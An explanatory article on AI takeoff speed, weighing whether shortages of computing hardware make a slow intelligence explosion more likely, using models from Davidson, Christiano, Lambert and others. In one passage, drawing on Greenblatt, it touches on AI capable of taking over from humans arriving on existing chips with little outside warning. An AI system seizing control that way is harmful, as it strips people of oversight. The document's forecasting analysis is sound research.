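# Whether Compute Bottlenecks Make a Slow AI Takeoff More Likely, and How to Tell

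## What takeoff speed means and where compute enters

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. People disagree about whether this will cause a surge in capability or whether a shortage of computing hardware will keep progress slower. Researchers call the work that AI chips do "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up AI training.

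Takeoff speed differs from AI timelines, which concern when advanced AI will arrive, and from continuity, which concerns whether capabilities improve along a predictable curve or in jumps. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that a fast takeoff can still be continuous if the rapid progress follows a pattern people could have extrapolated. Speed matters for safety because developers today find faults in one model and fix them in the next, and a fast takeoff would leave little time for that.

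### Three ways to measure it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Much of the current dispute is about takeoffs in his moderate range, so later writers have looked for finer tests.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposes calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical precedents for a faster takeoff, in which output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled over an interval four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and one between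 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for the older period are very sparse.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task, whether or not anyone deploys it, if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it, could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and would have enough compute to run the copies replacing people. Davidson acknowledges that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving might reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. In his simulations, the median time was about three years, with a 10th percentile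 of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

A third measure counts how many years of past progress AI developers fit into one calendar year. Takeoff is fast here if they fit in at least three years of progress at the pace that held before late 2025, and slow otherwise. Progress is usually measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applied this measure to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using the company's internal version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years of progress in one, and even the top of the interval is below three. However,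 outsiders cannot fully check METR's wider conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The years-of-progress measure depends heavily on its baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have risen two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Three years of progress at the faster rate would therefore count as six to nine years at the older rate. A baseline set just before late 2025 makes the test for a fast takeoff stricter than a baseline from, say, 2023 would.

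The three measures also cover different periods. Davidson's ends when AI can do all cognitive work as well as a human professional, which is about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson guessed that the step from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would take less than a year, so a person can consistently expect a ten-year takeoff on his measure followed by an abrupt step to superintelligence. The count of past years per year has no fixed start or end, which makes it a cruder description of the whole takeoff, but it can be used while takeoff is still under way.

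### Capabilities and the economy

Christiano's test measures output, which can lag behind capability. Davidson considered a similar definition, the number of years economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%, but decided against it because capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delay their effect on GDP.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that steady technical progress can also look sudden in the economic figures. The AI part of the economy starts out tiny, so even if it multiplies at a constant rate, it hardly changes the total until shortly before it dominates. A commenter on the post illustrated this with a simple model in which world output is the sum of human and AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from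 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI went from about 1% to 100% of human output, which took the total from about 1 unit to 2. Ordinary growth in human output makes this slightly more than a doubling, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI has added little more than 12% to the total. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the technology has improved at a constant exponential rate. The model leaves out complementarity, the tendency of people and AI to produce more together than they would separately. Strong complementarity means AI raises output earlier, which moves the result back towards a slow takeoff. The same commenter expected some reasonable ways of valuing output to show a fast takeoff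 and others a slow one. For a question about chips and research, measuring capability directly is therefore better, with GDP and revenue as secondary evidence.

### What developers use compute for

Training compute goes into producing a model that people will use or release, for example in a single run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a size developers had already reached when Davidson wrote in 2023. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas before such a run. A team with a new training algorithm might train a dozen small models with it and a dozen without, then compare them. Inference compute runs finished models, such as a thousand copies of a coding model that write and debug software for a laboratory's researchers.

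More training compute gives a more capable model, more inference compute gives a larger workforce of AI researchers, and more experiment compute lets those researchers test more of their ideas. Compute is a bottleneck when more or better researchers, human or AI, would add little because there isn't enough compute. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of compute for running AI workers rarely delayed automation. A shortage of compute for experiments was the more likely obstacle. He modelled experiments like machinery in a factory, where extra workers eventually have nothing to do because there isn't enough equipment. How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well research labour can replace compute.

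Chips can also move between uses. Hardware that has just finished training a model can run many copies of it the next day, and a company can shift chips from serving customers to research. A compute overhang is existing compute that can be put to a new use immediately.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so better software raises it even when the chips stay the same. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. If the developer doubles the number of chips and triples the software's efficiency, effective compute rises sixfold.

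An example with illustrative round numbers shows what a fast takeoff would require under this definition. Suppose physical compute for the largest training run grows fourfold a year and software efficiency doubles, so effective compute grows eightfold. Suppose also that every equal multiplication of effective compute brings an equal step in capability. Three years of progress then requires a 512-fold increase in effective compute (8 × 8 × 8). To fit this into one year on a fixed stock of chips, software efficiency would have to double nine times instead of once. If physical compute kept growing fourfold, seven doublings would be enough. If the developer could redirect enough chips to raise training compute 64-fold in the year, three would be enough.

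The assumption of equal steps has some empirical support. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years, a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models, took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. But the assumption is an extrapolation, and the framework behind it is simplified. The framework treats every algorithmic advance as equivalent to having more chips, doesn't include data as a separate input, and assumes that AI advances by improving and scaling up current methods rather than through a wholly new approach.

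### Three feedback loops

Progress could speed itself up through three loops, which Davidson and colleagues distinguish by what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, data and ways to use a finished model, and the improved models continue the research. This loop needs no new hardware. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Adjustments after the main training run take much less time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress alone could plausibly bring faster and faster advances, even if hardware stayed constant from the day AI could do all AI research. Whether it would depends largely on the returns to software research, meaning how much efficiency rises as research effort accumulates.

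In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. The number of factories stays the same, but each chip does more. This loop requires new hardware because a better design has no effect until factories produce it in quantity. Factories can start on a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many AI chips as already exist takes around twelve months, based on how fast NVIDIA's revenue from them has doubled. The delay could be shorter for the largest training runs if they received a bigger share of the new chips.

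The chip production loop also involves physical labour. AI and robots build more chip factories, which produce more chips, which train AI that can design better robots. A new factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate this loop last, since it covers everything from mining to construction and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. They expect software to come first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe and record their own work. They add that AI might shorten all these delays as it improves.

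An intelligence explosion could still happen if the software loop is weak. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with better chip technology added, and 90% with chip production as well. These figures are judgements based partly on historical data on how research effort has translated into better software and hardware, and they exclude obstacles such as regulation or war. An explosion that needed the hardware loops would be less sudden than one driven by software.

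### Fast or slow, compute-bound or not

Takeoff speed and the presence of a compute bottleneck are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Compute is the bottleneck | Compute is not the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Compute for AI development itself grows very quickly, through new chips or redirected ones | AI improves software rapidly on a roughly fixed stock of chips |
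| **Slow takeoff** | AI researchers have more ideas than they can test, and progress follows the supply of chips | Something else holds progress back, such as weak returns to research, regulation or a deliberate slowdown |

Most of the argument is between people who expect a fast takeoff on existing chips and people who expect a slow takeoff that requires new chips. It is easy to overlook the other two possibilities, a fast takeoff that requires new chips and a slow one on existing chips.

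A takeoff limited by compute can still be fast if compute grows quickly. In Davidson's simulations, most takeoffs of under a year came from cases in which AI needed only modestly more effective compute and developers could get much of it by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. In 2023 he estimated that this share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected that room for growth to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. He also assumed that the share would rise only about threefold a year, far less than the 64-fold jump in the arithmetic above. Developers would have to redirect chips much faster than that to meet the three-years-in-one threshold with little help from software.

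A slow takeoff can likewise have causes other than compute. Automation may speed up research only temporarily, with each further improvement then taking so much more effort that the pace falls back. Governments may restrict development, or companies may choose to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A slowdown that followed such an agreement would not be evidence of a chip shortage.

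## The case for a slow takeoff held back by compute

People who expect compute to slow takeoff generally still expect AI to keep improving. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed pool of chips and data until, say, ten years of progress take six months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that this has perhaps a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks it is more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he guessed around 2045 for AI that can do everything a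 remote worker does, so his timeline may have moved slightly earlier, though the two milestones differ.

### From experiments to a queue for chips

The argument for a slow takeoff starts from the fact that researchers usually have to test a new training method to find out whether it helps. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, calls the rate and scale of experimentation "the fundamental units of progress in AI".

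In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, the software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) argues that a team with AI assistance can write scripts, generate test configurations and fix failures in hours instead of days, but still needs power, clean data and time on a cluster of chips to find out whether an idea works. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones either, because some methods bring large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each input. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger run takes 100,000 times as much compute, so a team that could do only the smaller one might drop the idea.

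Each additional copy of an AI system doing research takes up chips that a laboratory could have used to run an experiment, train the next model or serve customers, whereas a human researcher's thinking uses none of the laboratory's computing capacity.

Chip supply also expands slowly, although recent growth seems to suggest otherwise. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, largely by using manufacturing capacity that already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and manufacturers could easily adapt these chips to train language models. Factories could also switch from other products to AI chips. Once AI has absorbed this spare capacity, further growth depends much more on building new factories.

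When chips limit research, faster thinking mostly lengthens the queue for them. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and its staff can prepare 100. AI assistants then let the staff prepare 1,000. The laboratory can still run only 100 a month, or fewer if the assistants use the same chips, so at least 900 wait. It can now choose the best of the 1,000, which helps, but it does not get ten times as many results.

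Economists make the same argument about any two complementary inputs, where more of one adds little without more of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which criticises the argument, quotes Epoch AI as arguing that if labour and compute are complements, software can drive an acceleration only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Progress can continue after that, but its pace depends on the supply of chips.

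### Christiano's argument from weaker versions

In 2018, Christiano argued for a slow takeoff without relying on a chip shortage. Because many people want to build powerful AI and a slightly worse version is easier to build, he expected someone to build the worse version first. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger version would bring. By the time the stronger version arrived, the economy would already have sped up, so takeoff would count as slow by his test of output doublings.

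"Slow" here means that AI has a larger effect earlier. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended the fast view, and Christiano went through the essay together in 2021, they began with its claim that the main disagreement is about how much AI will change the world before superintelligence exists, not about what happens afterwards. On the slow view, general-purpose AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. The fast view is compatible with almost any smaller figure, so rising revenue is some evidence for the slow view, but low revenue today would not refute it.

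The argument is weakest where an ability becomes useful only past some threshold. For example, an AI system might do research by building each step on its previous findings, so that a single undetected error ruins the project. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a hundred steps without error in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds in about 90%. The slightly worse version exists first, as Christiano predicted, but it is nearly useless on long projects. In real research, some errors can be caught and corrected, which makes the threshold less sharp.

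Christiano's argument indirectly supports the case that compute will slow takeoff. If weaker systems are useful, companies earn money from them and spend it on chips before stronger systems arrive. This leaves less idle hardware for a sudden jump in capabilities.

The 2018 essay no longer reflects what Christiano expects. He now thinks progress could be very rapid, and he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (see "What has been measured inside AI developers"). This does not show that the old argument was wrong, since chatbots and coding assistants did come before anything stronger. Someone can accept that weaker versions come first and still expect superintelligence to follow them quickly.

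### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI already helps improve itself but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff. He identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep producing better models. It must amplify itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three, and that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential. He calls this "lossy" self-improvement because more compute and more AI agents bring more waste and repetition.

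His specific objections draw on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. As evidence, Allen pointed to patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. Patents are only a rough measure of creativity. Progress could also accelerate even as problems get harder, because AI might add research capacity faster than the difficulty grows. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam tries to quantify this and concludes that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself (see "The case for a fast takeoff on existing chips").

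**The research that AI can automate is too narrow.** AI agents can already work directly on chips to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors on data it has not seen, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily make the model more useful to people. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product, lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together, whereas agents mostly optimise one number at a time. He remembers similar excitement during his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, which tried to automate the search for model designs but never changed his job.

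Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers this kind of objection by arguing that AI research has general measures of success. One is loss on unseen text, and others could be how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements also spread beyond the task that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing and images. Because people know about such successes in hindsight, these examples show that a gain on one measure can spread widely, but not how often this happens.

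Cindy Wu objects that most of the work lies in defining a good measure and finding data for it. Patel replies with a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. But his study covered pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it does not address Lambert's point about the last few per cent of post-training.

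**Each additional agent helps less.** Lambert thinks it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers in a data centre at one problem. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty. He says the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments will ultimately limit progress.

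He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a share *p* of a job can go *n* times faster and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose 60% of a research project is work that AI can speed up and 40% is waiting for experiments. If AI does its share ten times faster, the project goes about 2.2 times faster. If AI does it instantly, the project still goes only 2.5 times faster. Assuming that progress is proportional to the rate at which projects finish, the gain stays below the threefold threshold for a fast takeoff whenever waiting takes up more than a third of the original time. This calculation treats the split between work and waiting as fixed, but if thinking takes less time, researchers may redesign their projects to wait less.

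Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the point about parallel work more formally. Standard models of an intelligence explosion include how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to more research. Epoch adds how quickly better technology raises the limit on how well researchers can work in parallel. The friction Lambert describes would fade if AI became much better at dividing up research, but he doesn't estimate how soon that might happen.

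**People decide who gets resources.** AI companies spend enormous sums on research while trying to raise capital and turn compute into revenue. Their leaders choose which projects to back, and Lambert doubts they will give AI models billions of dollars of compute to run experiments from start to finish. AI now makes only local improvements, which use less than $1 million of resources a day. Lambert thinks human control over resources will always slow progress, though not by much.

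Lambert's essay therefore supports a slow takeoff more strongly than a compute bottleneck. Automated research isn't narrow because of a chip shortage. Parallel agents are limited mostly because they are hard to supervise and have similar ideas, although the time experiments take does depend partly on compute. The political problem directly concerns compute, but it is about how companies allocate it, which they could change without building more chips. If every laboratory's supply of chips doubled, most of the obstacles Lambert describes would remain.

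He expects AI to automate engineering and then basic model research, but sees no simple route from there to discoveries that open up a new approach. He still thinks AI could soon meet the everyday definition of artificial general intelligence, which is a drop-in replacement for most remote workers.

### Today's chips or a massive build-up

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks whether AI capable of taking over from humans will arrive on roughly today's hardware base or only after AI has helped to expand chip production. He counts the second case only if TSMC produces more than ten times the computing capacity it would otherwise have produced.

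Such a build-up would be hard to miss. Suppose OpenAI sold its AI's labour to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC uses to print chips, and chip production soared before anyone had AI that could take over. The world would see AI transforming a major industry. Building factories would slow further progress, and ASML and the Dutch government would gain influence over what happened next, which they might use to demand safety measures. Greenblatt also thinks that a tenfold expansion of chip factories would require AI to generate far more than $1 trillion of economic value a year, which would also be visible. If the same AI arrived on existing chips, much of the change could happen inside a few companies' data centres, with little warning for anyone else.

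This distinction only partly matches the one between fast and slow takeoff. Ordinary progress might produce dangerous AI on existing chips without a software explosion. A software explosion might also be too slow to produce dangerous AI before chip production expands.

Greenblatt argues that the trend in hardware spending cannot continue for long without a build-up in chip production. Individual AI companies have increased their hardware spending three- to fourfold a year, while total chip production has grown far more slowly, so AI companies have taken a larger share of it. When that share was about 20% at TSMC, he calculated that the trend would require more than TSMC's entire output by 2027. A leading company could buy chips that others already own, which could increase its supply up to tenfold once, enough for about two more years of threefold growth. He roughly estimates that by around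 2030, either spending growth will have to slow or TSMC will have to expand much faster than its trend (see "How fast the supply of chips, memory and power can grow").

One objection is that more chips would make AI progress faster, so a build-up need not mean that dangerous AI is far away. Greenblatt answers that if such AI takes until, say, 2040, the industry will probably have had the time and money to build many more factories. The build-up would then be a sign that AI had taken longer to arrive, even though the extra chips sped it up. The absence of a build-up is not reassuring, because there would also be none shortly before powerful AI arrived on existing chips.

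### Where critics attack the argument

Critics of the slow view rarely deny that AI research uses a great deal of compute. They attack particular steps.

Christiano questions how far progress has to wait for experiments. In a November 2026 lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that AI's advances in mathematics during October had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced similarly. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and faces more compute bottlenecks. A mathematician can check a proof without training a model, so the comparison holds only to the extent that thinking can advance AI research without experiments (see "What has been measured inside AI developers").

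Forethought disputes how many chips each advance needs. AI researchers might choose experiments better, run smaller ones or stop failing ones sooner. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to estimate (see "Whether research labour can replace experiment compute"). Davidson agrees that methods which help only at scale count against a software explosion. Some past efficiency gains appeared only as training runs grew, so a forecast that assumed the same gains with a fixed stock of chips would be too optimistic. He thinks the error is small if companies measure progress every few months, since compute grows relatively little between measurements. But he is guessing how they measure it, and he asks them to publish the data.

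The compute needed to run AI researchers looks like less of an obstacle if they can reduce how much they use. Better software would let the same chips run more of them, or run them faster, and leave compute for experiments. Kokotajlo also expects limitations such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has fully automated research (see "The case for a fast takeoff on existing chips").

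Others argue that a leading developer wouldn't have to wait for new chips, since it could redirect existing ones or buy a competitor's (see "How economies of scale and centralisation affect the pace"). AI might also speed up chip production.

Even if all these objections fail, waiting for chips only limits how fast research can go, and a limit of ten times the earlier pace would still allow a fast takeoff. The slow view is right only if the limit is below three times the earlier pace, or if ideas run out before research reaches the limit.

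## The case for a fast takeoff on existing chips

The same chip can do far more with better software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019. Human researchers found most of the improvements behind that drop, and their discoveries did not increase the number of human researchers. If AI did the research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster or more capable ones, to look for the next improvement.

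Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year. He imagined a leading laboratory replacing its few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many AI researchers, and thought they could fit a decade of that progress into a year or less, multiplying effective compute by about 100,000. The argument requires only that a much larger workforce continue an existing trend, without new chip factories or a sudden jump in ability.

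### How many AI researchers a fleet could run

Suppose a fleet has 200,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the software achieves 30% of that in practice. The fleet then performs 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If the model needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP to produce a token (a word or part of a word) and each copy produces 50 tokens per second, one copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The fleet can therefore run about 600,000 copies.

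Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a similar number in their 2025 Forethought paper on the software loop. They estimate that the compute needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words per second. They expected the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years because training runs were growing.

This calculation counts only arithmetic. Chips also have to store the model and the text each copy is working on, and fetch data from memory for every token. On long research tasks, memory may limit the number of copies well before arithmetic does. The developer also needs chips for training, experiments and customers. If it used a quarter of its chips to run AI researchers, it could run at most 150,000 copies.

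A copy may also do much less or much more work than one human researcher. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. At 1,000 seconds, the full fleet of 600,000 copies would do the work of 600 people. But Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says AI already works at about ten times human speed and could work nights and weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person. At that rate, the same fleet would do the work of 30 million people. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how much research they would produce, but any improvement in efficiency increases that number. If software halves the compute each copy needs, the same chips could run 1.2 million copies instead of 600,000.

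### When improvements speed each other up

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

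Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

The returns to software research, *r*, express this as a single number: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, then *S* is proportional to *E* to the power *r*. Doubling *S* requires multiplying *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. Meanwhile, the workforce has doubled. Dividing the growth in effort by the growth in the workforce gives the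 change in time:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes 30 days, the next ones take about 24, 19 and 15. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes 30 days, so 12 doublings in a year make software about 4,000 times as efficient. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the first five take about 30, 40, 54, 73 and 98 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this gain with the recent yearly improvement from software and hardware together.

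Taken literally, the rule for *r* = 1.5 leads to infinite efficiency in less than five months, which would require the time for one turn of the loop to shrink towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that progress can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date. Since training a new leading model takes about three months, doublings could come every two weeks only if AI greatly shortened training or found improvements that did not require a new model.

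### What history suggests about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates research by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in human research effort. The best data come from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and obtained a central estimate of 1.4 for *r*, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4.

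Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates of *r* for four other areas: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Only chess is below the threshold of 1, but all four areas are less relevant to today's leading AI than image recognition. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that *r* is at least as high for language models.

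The estimate for image recognition is compatible with either accelerating or slowing progress, since its range extends well below 1. Counting researchers also misses changes in their skill. Past researchers had more compute each year, so some of the gains credited to their effort may have come from larger experiments.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to correct for such differences. They started from 1.4 and made five adjustments.

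| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training produces more capable models as well as more copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, better prompts and tools improve a model after its main training | about 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can't look for easy gains at ever larger scales of hardware | about 1.7 |
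| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | about 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above 1 and depends on several judgements. For example, without the second adjustment but with the others unchanged, *r* would be about 0.8 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this uncertainty by giving *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60% that progress would initially accelerate.

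### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what happens once AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed that the number of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would bring more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. For comparison, three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

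They assumed that half of recent progress came from software and half from computing hardware. With hardware fixed, three years' worth of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. Four inputs determine whether the simulation reaches that amount.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times the earlier pace, with a median of 8. In one survey, five AI researchers gave answers that correspond to about a tenfold speed-up in software when asked for the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about each source of gains separately. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up, in which having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, because they get in each other's way, and making each one 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and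 Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

If an eightfold speed-up in software lasts through the first year, it produces four years' worth of overall progress. Whether it lasts depends on the second input, *r*.

The third input is the return to parallel work, *p*, which measures how much the pace of progress rises when the workforce doubles. Its median is 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%. Including *p* changes the exponent in the rule above to *p*(1/*r* − 1), which makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. The table below applies this rule with *p* = 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had been doubling every three months, so six years of software progress is 24 doublings. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the eventual limit on software.

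| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Initial software speed-up needed for three years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.93 | about 3-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 6-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | about 20-fold |

A fast takeoff is therefore possible even if the loop never sustains itself. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but a large enough initial speed-up still produces three years of progress before the pace falls back. An *r* slightly above 1 doesn't produce a fast takeoff if the initial speed-up is small.

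The final input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guessed that the first AI able to automate research would take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, compared with perhaps 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would then make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They expected software to improve well beyond this, because people see little data for the size of their brains and spend only part of their lives studying anything relevant. In total, they estimated that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. They call this input a massive uncertainty, and there is little historical evidence for the upper end. Epoch found a hundredfold gain in efficiency for GPT-2 over three years but no examples of much larger gains. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that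 a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain.

The limit matters most for the 20% figure, because ten years of progress in one would probably require both a distant limit and returns that stay favourable until software came close to it. A nearby limit matters less for three years of progress in one.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their exact numbers. Their model leaves out growth in chips, which makes its estimates of progress too low, but it also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, which may be too high (see "Whether research labour can replace experiment compute"). They also tested versions in which AI takes over research gradually or has to train new models from scratch, and more than three years of progress in one year remained likely.

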